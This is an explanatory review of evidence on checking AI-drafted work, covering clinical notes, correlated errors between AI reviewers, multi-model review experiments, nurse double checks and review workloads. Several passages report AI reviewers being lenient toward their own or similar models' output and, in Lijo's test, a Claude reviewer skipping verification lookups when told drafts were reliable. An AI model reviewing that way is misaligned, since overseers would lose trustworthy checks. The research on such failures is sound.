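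In live use, the time savings are less clear. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In one, doctors with access to drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply, and sent longer replies. Another found no change in reading or writing time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that a New York University study found a saving of about 20 seconds per reply, which reviewing and editing might cancel out. The doctors who spent longer reading may have been checking the drafts carefully, or may only have had a second text to read.

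Doctors in live pilots also used few of the drafts. Hu and colleagues report usage rates of 12%, 17.5% and 20% in three pilots. A later review by Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, also found low adoption, and clinicians almost always had to edit a draft before they sent it. This suggests that doctors don't simply approve every draft. But it doesn't show how often they missed errors in the drafts they did use, which were presumably the ones that looked best.

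Clinicians admit that they don't check everything AI drafts for them. Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026), in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, surveyed 126 staff at a Romanian hospital, of whom 56 used AI for clinical documents at least weekly. These regular users said they checked an average of 70% of outputs line by line. Nearly two-thirds had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care. Users who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of outputs, though the link was modest. People tend to overstate their diligence, so the true average may be lower.

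### Why an edit rate is not a detection rate

Hospitals can't run a simulation every week, and they rarely know how many errors their drafts contain. Software can easily count how much of each draft a doctor changes, which makes that number a tempting measure of checking.

Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, reported how much doctors edited AI-drafted notes in a two-month pilot at a Californian health system in 2024. The software listened to consultations and drafted the notes, which the doctors then reviewed and approved. In the 960 notes with editing data, doctors changed a median of 9.0% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited.

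Those 143 notes may have gone unedited because they were correct. The doctors also rated 356 drafts for errors and had no concerns about 68% of them. If the drafts in general were that good, all 143 could have been correct. It is equally possible that the doctors signed all of them without reading them. The pilot did not match the ratings to the editing data, so its figures fit both explanations.

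Edits don't prove that a doctor found errors, either. The pilot's ear, nose and throat specialists had no concerns about any of the 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 of their notes with editing data. They must have been changing mostly style, or adding detail they did not count as missing. Across all the doctors, the average share of words changed ran from 1.9% to 69.3%, which probably reflects taste more than the number of errors.

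Suppose two doctors each receive 100 drafts, of which 30 contain one error. The first doctor rewords 85 drafts but corrects ten errors, for a miss rate of 67%. The second changes 25 drafts and corrects an error in each, for a miss rate of 17%. A manager who judged them by how many drafts they edited would wrongly conclude that the first doctor was better at catching errors.

In the patient-message simulation, at least 65% of the 20 doctors missed each error, but at most 45% sent the faulty draft unedited. So at least 20%, or four doctors, edited each faulty draft and still left the error in.

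The error ratings in the Californian pilot have a similar weakness. Doctors reported omissions in 18% of the drafts they rated and invented content in 11.5%. In 5.3% they found an error they thought could cause serious harm if uncorrected, such as a statement that the patient had diabetes when she did not. But the doctors rated drafts from their own consultations, so the count leaves out any errors they missed. The true rates could be higher, but the pilot's data can't show by how much.

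Edit rates are still of some use. Taylor and colleagues recommend tracking the share of unedited notes over time. If a doctor who used to edit most of her notes starts signing them unedited, either the drafts have improved or she has stopped reading them, and somebody should find out which.

### What only the requester knows

There is a strong case for letting the requester check the draft, because she often knows things that nobody else does. One draft in the Californian pilot left out what a patient had told the doctor about weight loss, fatigue and a change of medication. The doctor rated the potential for harm 4 out of 5. A colleague who had only the finished note would not have noticed the omission.

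Clinicians who know the case add facts that the AI system lacked or got wrong. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Of 713 edited passages, 40.0% involved tests, procedures or orders, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medication and only 7.2% language style. In one typical correction, a clinician changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. The researchers chose only notes that clinicians had edited, so the results can't show how many errors the clinicians missed. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations similarly found that AI drafts often missed clinical context, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026).

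The proofreading experiments also suggest that requesters have some advantage in checking drafts, since students who knew how an essay should read caught more of its errors. Requesters also remember the event best just after it happens. The Californian doctors rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. If a reviewer asks about the note the following week, the doctor won't remember much of the visit clearly.

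All this is a good reason for the requester to read the draft first. It is a weaker reason for her to be the only reader, because knowing a fact does not guarantee that she will notice when the draft gets it wrong. Nor did the doctors in the patient-message simulation need private knowledge to find most of the errors. Any primary care doctor can recognise a misspelt medicine or the signs of a blood clot, and most of them still missed these. A second reader could have caught them without ever meeting the patient. (The section "What a second human reviewer adds, and at what workload" covers a study of dictated notes that passed through three stages of checking, and how much a reviewer can read with care.)

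The second reader can also learn some of what the requester knows. The emergency doctors in Seoul worked from stored records, and five of the six still found the invented splint. Taylor and colleagues suggest that in future studies several reviewers compare each note with a transcript of the consultation, which would show them what the patient said that the note left out. The doctor would still have to add anything she saw but did not say aloud. In the consulting firm, the reviewer already has the brief and source files, and the analyst could add her notes of the phone calls.

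## What a second AI reviewer adds

The benefit of a second AI reviewer depends on error correlation, the degree to which the two reviewers miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses 30% of the errors in a draft and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%, since 30% of 30% is 9%. AI systems often fail on the same things, and in that case the two together miss more than 9%.

### The arithmetic of two reviewers

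Call the two miss rates m1 and m2, and the error correlation r. The chance that both reviewers miss a given error is:

m1·m2 + r·√(m1(1 − m1)·m2(1 − m2))

The first term is the share of errors both reviewers would miss by chance alone. The second term adds to it in proportion to r, the ordinary correlation between whether the first reviewer missed the error and whether the second did. With both miss rates at 30%, the first term is 0.09 and the square root is 0.21. Out of 100 errors, both reviewers miss 9 if r is 0, 19.5 if r is 0.5, and 30 if r is 1.

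Suppose the two reviewers are copies of one model. If r is 1, the second copy misses exactly what the first missed, so the firm has paid for a second review that finds nothing new. If r is 0, all errors are equally hard for the model to catch, and each miss is due to chance. Neither extreme is likely, because models generate text partly at random, so two runs differ, but the model will miss some errors every time.

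An r of 0.5 could arise if the model can never find about 18 of the 100 errors and misses 15% of the other 82 at random. One copy then misses 30 errors and two copies miss 19.5. A third copy reduces that to about 18, and further copies hardly help because the remaining errors are ones the model can't find.

The correlation also depends on what the reviewers receive. Two AI reviewers that share an outdated source, like the hospital report's price list, will miss the same errors even if different companies built them. But r can fall below zero if each reviewer tends to catch the errors the other misses, for example if one checks only the figures and the other only the contract terms.

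### Separate authors with the same mistakes

Software engineers met this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a voting system runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer. The method was supposed to make software very reliable, on the assumption that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

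Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and had to pass 200 tests before entering the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random cases. The programs were individually very good, and six never failed. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases. If they had failed independently at the same individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

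Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They did not blame the specification, which had already been corrected during earlier use.

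Knight and Leveson had tested one small problem, and they concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. Some of its proponents attacked the result anyway, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed their work.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of the students. Forty-eight of the agents' programs passed the entry tests. Two or more failed together on 429 of a million cases, against an expected 115. Many of the programs used the circle that passes through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs from several companies'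 models.

Voting still helped, reducing failures from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. More than half of all the failures came from one very bad program, which any two better ones could outvote. But a vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share, and the worst trios failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a similar partial benefit across 224 programming problems and twelve models. Majority votes among three or five programs achieved 43% to 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the versions, the share fell below 30%. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even when the new prompt asked for an unconventional solution. The result may not carry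 over from writing code to reviewing work, but it is a reason to doubt that telling a second copy of a model to be sceptical makes it independent.

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly. In one collection of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong answers. In another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 12.7%. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies.

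This agreement rate leaves out how often two models fail on the same question, so it is not the r of the formula. It still matters for review, because a reviewing model that would give the same wrong answer as the drafting model will confirm the error. When Kim and colleagues had models mark other models' answers, each judge scored less accurate models too high because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

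Some of the agreement may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models were marked wrong on, and in some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) also found shared errors on a specialised subject. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

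In that study, at least one of the models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but that answer often lost the vote. Instead of voting, two AI reviewers can each list the errors they find, and a person can examine every item, including those that only one reviewer raised. The drawback is that the person also has to examine every false alarm.

### Four ways to separate the reviewer from the drafter

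An organisation can separate an AI reviewer from the drafter by opening a fresh session, by hiding earlier reviews, by restricting what else the reviewer receives, or by using a different model. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared arrangements of all four kinds. (Song worked alone, and the paper has nothing to do with the discharge-note study by Song, Park and colleagues.)

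Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 30 short drafts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted five errors in each, 150 in all, such as a wrong fact, a contradiction or a missing function. Song ran each of ten review arrangements three times on every draft, for a total of 900 sessions. A program compared the reviewers' findings with the list of planted errors.

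Precision is the share of a reviewer's findings that match a planted error. Recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer finds, or one minus the miss rate. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only when both are high. A reviewer who lists eight findings and thereby catches two of five planted errors has a precision of 25%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 31%. Song calculated all three for each session and averaged them:

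| Reviewer | What it received | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | Whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same model, second pass in that session | Conversation and first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Same model, fresh session | Request and draft | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same model, fresh session | Draft only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | Request and draft | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
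| GPT-5.4 | Draft only | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | Request and draft | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Draft only | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | Request and draft | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Draft only | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |

A fresh session made little difference. With only the draft to read, the model scored 28.6%, against 27.1% in the session that had produced the draft. If the session made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time (p = 0.26). The model caught an average of 1.4 of the five errors in both sessions, but it listed 4.5 findings in the fresh session instead of 5.6, so it raised fewer false alarms.

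This weakens Song's March 2026 claim. The first version of *Cross-Context Review*, based on the same sessions, reported a clear advantage for fresh-session review. The claim was based on the first of three runs, in which the fresh sessions scored 37.2% and the original sessions 25.7%. In the second run, the original sessions scored higher, at 28.6% to 25.0%.

Song later audited the records and found that 92% of the findings in the third same-session run appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Nobody can confirm that a model produced them, so Song excluded the run. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead statistically significant (p = 0.043), so the conclusion depends on whether one trusts those records.

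Hiding earlier reviews has somewhat better support. When the model reviewed the draft a second time in the same session, with its first review visible, it scored 21.7%. This was the only arrangement that did significantly worse than a fresh session with the draft alone. Part of the drop may come from the second prompt, which told the model to concentrate on things it had not yet pointed out, so its second list may have left out errors it had already reported. Song also describes an earlier pilot in which a second and third AI system could see the conclusions of the one before and agreed with them. This might happen because a reviewer that has just read "the cost table is correct" has less reason to check the table. If a firm uses two AI reviewers, each should finish its list before anyone combines them.

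The case for withholding the original request from the reviewer is weaker. In a fresh session, the same model scored 28.6% with the draft alone and 23.8% with both the draft and the request, but the difference was not significant. Removing the request made no difference to GPT-5.4's score. It raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 2.2 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3.0, though Flash's gain shrinks to 0.9 if failed sessions count as zero. Song suggests that a reviewer that sees the request may check only whether the draft complies with it, and overlook contradictions.

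For most office work, withholding the request on this evidence would be a mistake, because a reviewer who hasn't seen the client's brief can't notice that the hospital report leaves out something the client asked for. It makes more sense to give the reviewer the brief and the source files but withhold the drafter's explanations and opinions. None of Song's reviewers received source files, so the experiment can't show how much the files would have helped.

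Using a different model helped only when that model was strong. GPT-5.4 found nearly 40% of the planted errors, compared with 27.1% for the drafting model in a fresh session, although its F1 was not significantly higher. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model, found fewer errors than the drafting model. The type of draft also seemed to matter. On tutorials, all six arrangements with a different model scored higher than all four with the drafting model, but on code the drafting model in a fresh session scored highest. Song did not test these differences for significance.

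Outside models also raise false alarms because of gaps in their own knowledge. By a rough keyword count, these gaps caused 187 of their 1,995 false alarms, and most of the 187 were claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. A person who knows the tool can dismiss such a claim, but someone who doesn't may change a sentence that was right.

### What two reviews found together

In the first run, the same model in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, each with the draft alone. Both found 35 of these, so together they found 85 (56.7%) and missed 65. Their individual miss rates were 62.7% and 57.3%. Under the formula, they would both have missed about 54 errors if r were 0, and the 65 they actually missed correspond to an r of about 0.31.

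The averages in the table are misleading for testing whether the two reviewers are independent, because the published pair used the best of one reviewer's three runs. Those runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, for an average recall of 27.1%. With that average and the other reviewer's 39.8%, the formula predicts that two independent reviewers would find 56.1% of the errors. This is almost exactly what the pair found, so the reviewers appear independent. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7%, and the published figure is the highest of these.

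Two fresh-session reviews by the original model found 64 errors between them (42.7%). The mixed pair's 14-point advantage is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 22.0 points). But GPT-5.4 alone also found 64 errors, so the advantage doesn't necessarily show that different models have different blind spots.

The formula can separate the two explanations. The reported totals imply that one of the two same-model reviews was the run that found 56 errors. The other found either 37 or 29, so the correlation between them (r) was about 0.49 or 0.36. If r had been 0.31, as in the mixed pair, the two reviews together would have found between 65 and 70 errors. The lower correlation therefore explains at most about six of the mixed pair's 21 extra errors. The rest came from GPT-5.4 being better at finding these errors.

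Song's own comparison gives a similar result. On the 29 drafts without a failed session, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, which is not a significant difference. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the mixed pair's total only from 85 to 87. A firm that uses two AI reviews would probably gain more from choosing the strongest reviewer than from using two different ones, though it can often do both.

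Song also tried the comparison on published results from an older set of models, which only had to say whether a response contained an error. The mixed pair's advantage was 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −1.2 to 2.2. Where the mixed pair caught more errors, it also raised more false alarms, so it may only have been more inclined to flag responses. This doesn't support the main result, but the models and the task were too different for it to refute that result either.

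All these numbers are tentative. The work has one author and no formal peer review. The same-model records contain no raw model output, so even the runs that Song kept are unverified. The matching program could credit a reviewer for pointing to the right line without identifying the error, and nobody checked its decisions by hand. It could also miss correct findings, because it compared them with Korean text while 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English. GPT-5.4 ran in a tool that could read files in its working folder, and there is no record of which folder that was. Song disclosed all of this, but the exact percentages could change in a careful repetition.

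### Why a fresh session helped so little

The tiny gain from a fresh session is surprising given the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured. If the old conversation makes a model lenient, the model should review better without it.

One possible reason is that the tasks differ. In the code experiment GPT-5 had to rate a patch, whereas Song's reviewers had to find errors and describe them. Leniency can affect a rating only if the model can detect, at least to some degree, that the work is bad. GPT-5 evidently could, since its ratings in a new conversation were almost perfect. Song's reviewer found barely a quarter of the errors even in a fresh session, so its main problem was probably failing to detect them. A model might also list the same errors in both sessions but still be more likely to rate its own draft acceptable. Song's experiment would not have shown this because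 it scored only the lists.

It may also matter who made the errors. Song planted them in separate sessions, so the reviewer was not reviewing its own mistakes even when it stayed in the original conversation. Self-attribution bias is usually weaker for work the model has not just generated. This can't be the whole explanation, because the blind spot Tsui measured also involved planted errors. But Tsui didn't ask the models to look for errors. Song did, which may have had the same effect as adding the word "Wait".

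The gain may also be larger than it looks. Scores for the same arrangement varied by more than 13 points between runs, and only two same-session runs remained after the exclusion. That variation could easily hide a real advantage of several points, and the fresh-session reviews in English may have scored too low.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) gives some support to the first explanation. Its models judged whether solutions were correct, without having to list errors, and tended to accept wrong solutions from themselves and their own model family. Strong reasoning models gained least from checking their own solutions and most from having a model from another family check them. However, models also accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions resembled the solver's, which could reflect shared ignorance rather than leniency.

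None of the 2026 experiments distinguishes between these explanations. Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues measured how programs fail, not how models review them, and Song did not ask for a verdict on each draft. A decisive experiment would use drafts containing the model's own natural errors and have the model both list the errors and rate the draft, in the original session and in a fresh one. If only the ratings differed between sessions, a fresh session would matter mainly where a model's verdict determines what happens next, as when an AI system approves a pull request. In the meantime, there is little reason not to use a fresh session, since it takes very little effort.

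## What a second human reviewer adds, and at what workload

Human checking can remove a large share of the errors in machine-made text. *For the record* reports that it cut the proportion of dictated clinical notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. Two people checked each note in turn, and the first removed most of the errors.

### Three versions of a dictated note

The figures come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which studied 217 notes that 144 doctors dictated in 2016 at hospitals in Massachusetts and Colorado. Speech-recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor who dictated the note then reviewed and signed it.

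The researchers played each recording repeatedly and at different speeds to make their own transcript, then compared all three versions with it. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's future care. In one case the software transcribed Rapamune, a drug for transplant patients, as verapamil, a heart drug.

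| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Clinically significant errors | Notes with at least one such error |
|---|---|---|---|
| After machine transcription | 7.4 | 468 | 138 (63.6%) |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 41 | 32 (14.7%) |
| After the doctor's signature | 0.3 | 21 | 17 (7.8%) |

The transcriptionists removed 427 of the 468 clinically significant errors, or 91%. The doctors removed 20 of the remaining 41, or 49%. These are net figures, because people who edit a note can also add errors.

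The comparison puts the doctors at a disadvantage, because they received only the errors that the transcriptionists had missed or could not resolve. Still, some doctors can't have read the notes closely. When transcriptionists could not make out a word, they typically left a blank between question marks for the doctor to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still contained these marks, and in three the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note recorded a "grown mass" where the doctor had said "groin mass".

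A doctor who dictates a note is one of its drafters, so only the transcriptionist was a separate reviewer. A hospital that drops the transcriptionist and leaves the doctor to check the software's text therefore can't count on reaching 7.8%. If the doctors had caught the same 49% of the original 468 errors, about 240 would have remained. They would probably have done better, since many of the original errors were glaring. The doctors also added information to 59 of the notes, which no transcriptionist could have done.

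These results are dated, because the software was a 2016 product built to reproduce the doctor's words. Newer systems process a whole consultation and select what goes in the note. In *For the record*, 1.47% of note sentences from such systems contained invented content, and 3.45% of transcript sentences had content that the notes omitted. A transcriptionist with the recording can easily tell that "grown" should be "groin", but deciding whether a note may leave out a patient's remark about tiredness takes clinical judgement. The transcription study is good evidence that a separate reader with the source in hand can remove most transcription errors, but it doesn't show what share of such omissions that reader would find.

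### Trials of double-checking in medication

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent double check, each nurse compares the drug, dose and patient with the prescription without hearing the other's answer. Researchers can measure the benefit fairly easily, because a dose either matches the prescription or doesn't.

In a randomised simulation from 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals administered medicines with planted errors. Nurses who checked alone found 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who checked independently found 77.7%. If each nurse in a pair had missed errors at the single-check rate, and their misses had overlapped only by chance, the pair would have missed about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, so the second nurse provided roughly half the improvement expected from full independence.

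The benefit depended on experience. Experienced nurses found 63.2% of errors working alone and 82.5% with an independent double check. Nurses with less than five years' experience found 73.0% alone and 67.0% with the double check, a difference that could be due to chance. The double check added about five minutes to each set of medicines.

*A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) also found a benefit in simulated care. According to a later summary of the trial, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses who double-checked identified the planted errors, compared with 2 of 22 pairs in the single-check group. Two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked still failed to identify the errors.

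The benefit is harder to find on real wards. In a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses through 5,140 doses. When the rules required a double check, nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses if they did the check and 71 if they didn't. These errors include departures from hospital procedure as well as wrong drugs and doses. But only 36 of the 3,563 doses that required a double check received an independent one. For 3,296 of the 3,563, one nurse gave the other information that could influence her, such as the name of the drug. The null result therefore applies to checks in which the second nurse already knew what she was supposed to find.

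Nurses in the same hospital sometimes double-checked when they didn't have to. They made 29 errors per 100 doses with these optional checks and 37 without them. The difference was statistically significant, but the nurses chose when to double-check. Less experienced nurses asked for optional checks more often, perhaps because they had a specific doubt, which a second person can be more useful in settling.

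Other null results come from studies too small to detect a benefit. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that switched from double to single checks for a group of medicines. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. With so few reports, even a large change in the error rate could have gone undetected, and incident reports include only errors that someone noticed.

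*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older comparison that did find a small difference, with 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines under double checks and 2.98 under single checks. That is one error fewer for about every 1,160 medicines. The second nurse in Sydney spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, and at that pace preventing one error would take about 124 hours of nursing time. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different settings.

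Experts read this evidence differently. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found too little evidence to conclude that double checks lead to fewer errors than single checks. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety body, agreed that good studies were lacking but still recommended that hospitals use independent double checks selectively. The 2026 simulation supports a position between the two, that independent checks can work, but less well than the arithmetic implies and apparently not for everyone.

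A nurse checks a few items against one prescription, whereas the reviewer of a thirty-page report must compare hundreds of claims with many sources, so the detection rates won't apply to reports. The practical lesson from the Sydney wards probably still applies, because a colleague who is told "the costs are fine, could you just look it over?" has received the same kind of hint as a nurse who is told the name of the drug.

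### When each checker relies on the other

When two people check the same work, each can put in less effort because the other is also checking it, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The first checker may pass a doubtful item because someone else will look at it, and the second may skim because a competent colleague already has.

In the earlier example, two independent reviewers who each missed 30% of errors together missed only 9%. If each relaxed and missed 55%, together they would miss about 30%, which is no better than one careful reviewer and takes twice the work.

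The 2026 simulation found signs of this. Among early-career nurses, detection was 26% higher when they checked alone than when they were the first of two checkers. This could explain why the double check did not help them, although a junior nurse might also perform worse simply because a colleague is present.

Nurses describe the same problem. In interviews for *Double checking medicines*, most participants thought that colleagues double-checked inconsistently. They mentioned reduced responsibility, deference to authority, lack of time, and going through the check automatically. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip or weaken these checks, also lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Deference matters in offices too, because a junior reviewer may hesitate to correct a partner's writing.

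A reviewer may also relax because the drafter has a good reputation. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with AI reviewers, which let him control what each reviewer believed. A Claude model checked short briefs containing nine financial figures for three companies. It could look up the correct figures one line at a time, and its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as 10 hours. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure.

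When the reviewing model was given the true error rate, no brief went out with a wrong figure. When Lijo instead told it that only 3% of drafts were wrong, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 9 of the 40 briefs went out with a wrong figure. The model corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so every failure came from a missing lookup. A warning to treat the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, the model described the 3% figure as unverified but made no lookups.

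These were single-model tests with the costs written into the prompt, and Lijo says they are not direct evidence about people. They do separate two failures that are easily confused in human studies, which are looking at an error without recognising it and never looking at all. To tell which is happening, a firm should record what its reviewers compared with the sources as well as what they reported. It should also be careful about telling reviewers that a drafting system is usually right, since a reviewer who believes this has a reason to check less.

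### A company that doubled its output

Independence and effort both become harder to maintain as the number of drafts grows. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied this at a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double engineers' output, which the company measured in merged pull requests, within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

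By April 2026, each active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. AI may have caused only part of this increase. The main estimate, which removes changes common to the whole company, is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of about 1.46. Whatever the cause, the company's volume of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of people reviewing them by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61.

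Human review thinned out as a result:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for reviews that produced comments, so the extra pull requests got either approval without comment or no human review. Since volume tripled while the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%, the number of pull requests that no human reviewed must have grown roughly ninefold.

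It seems unlikely that reviewers read twice as many changes, most of them longer than before, with the same care and found less to comment on. But an approval without comments doesn't prove that the review was careless, any more than an unedited clinical note does.

The usual quality measures barely changed. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These results could mean that the company had been doing more human review than it needed, or that the AI reviewers made up for the reduction in human review.

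The data don't settle this. Developers usually reverse a change because it causes visible trouble soon after release, so reversals can miss security holes, rare failures and hard-to-maintain code. The merge rate is even less informative, since it depends on how strict the reviewers are. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they don't rule out some loss of quality. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new code repositories.

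Pull requests that received a written human comment took longer to finish after the increase. Before it, nine in ten were finished within about 63 hours. The time needed to finish nine in ten peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall average improved sooner, but only because more changes were bypassing this kind of review.

### How a backlog forms

A small increase in drafts can cause a much larger increase in delay. Suppose one reviewer can clear an average of 10 drafts a day. If an average of 8 arrive, she holds each for half a day, counting both the wait and the review. If 9.5 arrive, she holds each for two days. The average hold, in days, is:

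1 ÷ (drafts she can clear per day − drafts that arrive per day)

So 1 ÷ (10 − 8) is 0.5, and 1 ÷ (10 − 9.5) is 2. The formula assumes that drafts arrive at random around a steady average, that review times follow an exponential distribution (many short reviews and a few long ones), and that she eventually reviews every draft.

Arrivals rose by only 19% in this example, but the delay quadrupled. At 8 drafts a day, the reviewer has a fifth of her time free, so she can quickly clear the backlog from a busy morning. At 9.5 drafts a day, she has only a twentieth free, and a backlog from Monday may last into the following week. If 10 or more drafts arrive each day, the queue keeps growing.

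Real work may be more regular than this. If every review took exactly the same time, the average hold would be shorter but would still more than triple, from 0.3 days to 1.05 days.

A reviewer under this pressure can also keep the queue short by reading faster. If arrivals doubled from 8 drafts a day to 16, she would have to be able to clear 18 a day to return each one in half a day as before. In an eight-hour day, her time per draft would fall from 48 minutes to 27, and a manager who looked only at turnaround would not see the change.

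Adding reviewers helps more if they share one queue. If two such reviewers had separate queues of 8 drafts a day, a draft would take half a day on average to get through review. If they shared one queue of 16 a day, it would take about 0.28 days, because neither would sit idle while the other had a backlog. But a draft that needs a specialist can't go to whoever is free.

None of this gives a universal limit on how much a person can read carefully. The patient-safety organisation ECRI, arguing for double checks, cites a 2001 experiment in which independent pharmacy checks caught 95% of planted errors, regardless of workload or time on shift. But comparing medicines with an order is a narrower task than judging a report, and the experiment may not have included workloads as heavy as those AI drafting can create. To find its own limit, a firm has to measure how many errors its reviewers find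 at different workloads.

### Measuring what reviewers find

One method is to have someone other than the reviewer plant errors in a copy of a real draft, keep a list of them, and count how many the reviewer reports. If she reports 14 of 20, her miss rate on those errors is 30%. The result also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors the draft contained. If she found 7 real errors and catches real errors at the same 70% rate, there were about 10, and about 3 remain. Whoever planted the errors must make sure the copy never goes to a client.

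Twenty errors is a small test, so with 14 found, her long-run detection rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 88% (a 95% confidence interval). A firm should combine results over several months before it compares two reviewers, or the same reviewer on quiet and busy days.

The choice of errors affects the score even more. Lijo warns that planted errors can make detection look better than it is. He copied some of his wrong figures from another company in the same brief, which left a visible duplicate. The reviewer caught 89% of these, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds. A firm that plants misspellings will learn little about how well its reviewers catch outdated prices. It would do better to plant the kinds of mistakes that clients or colleagues have found in past work, and to include omissions.

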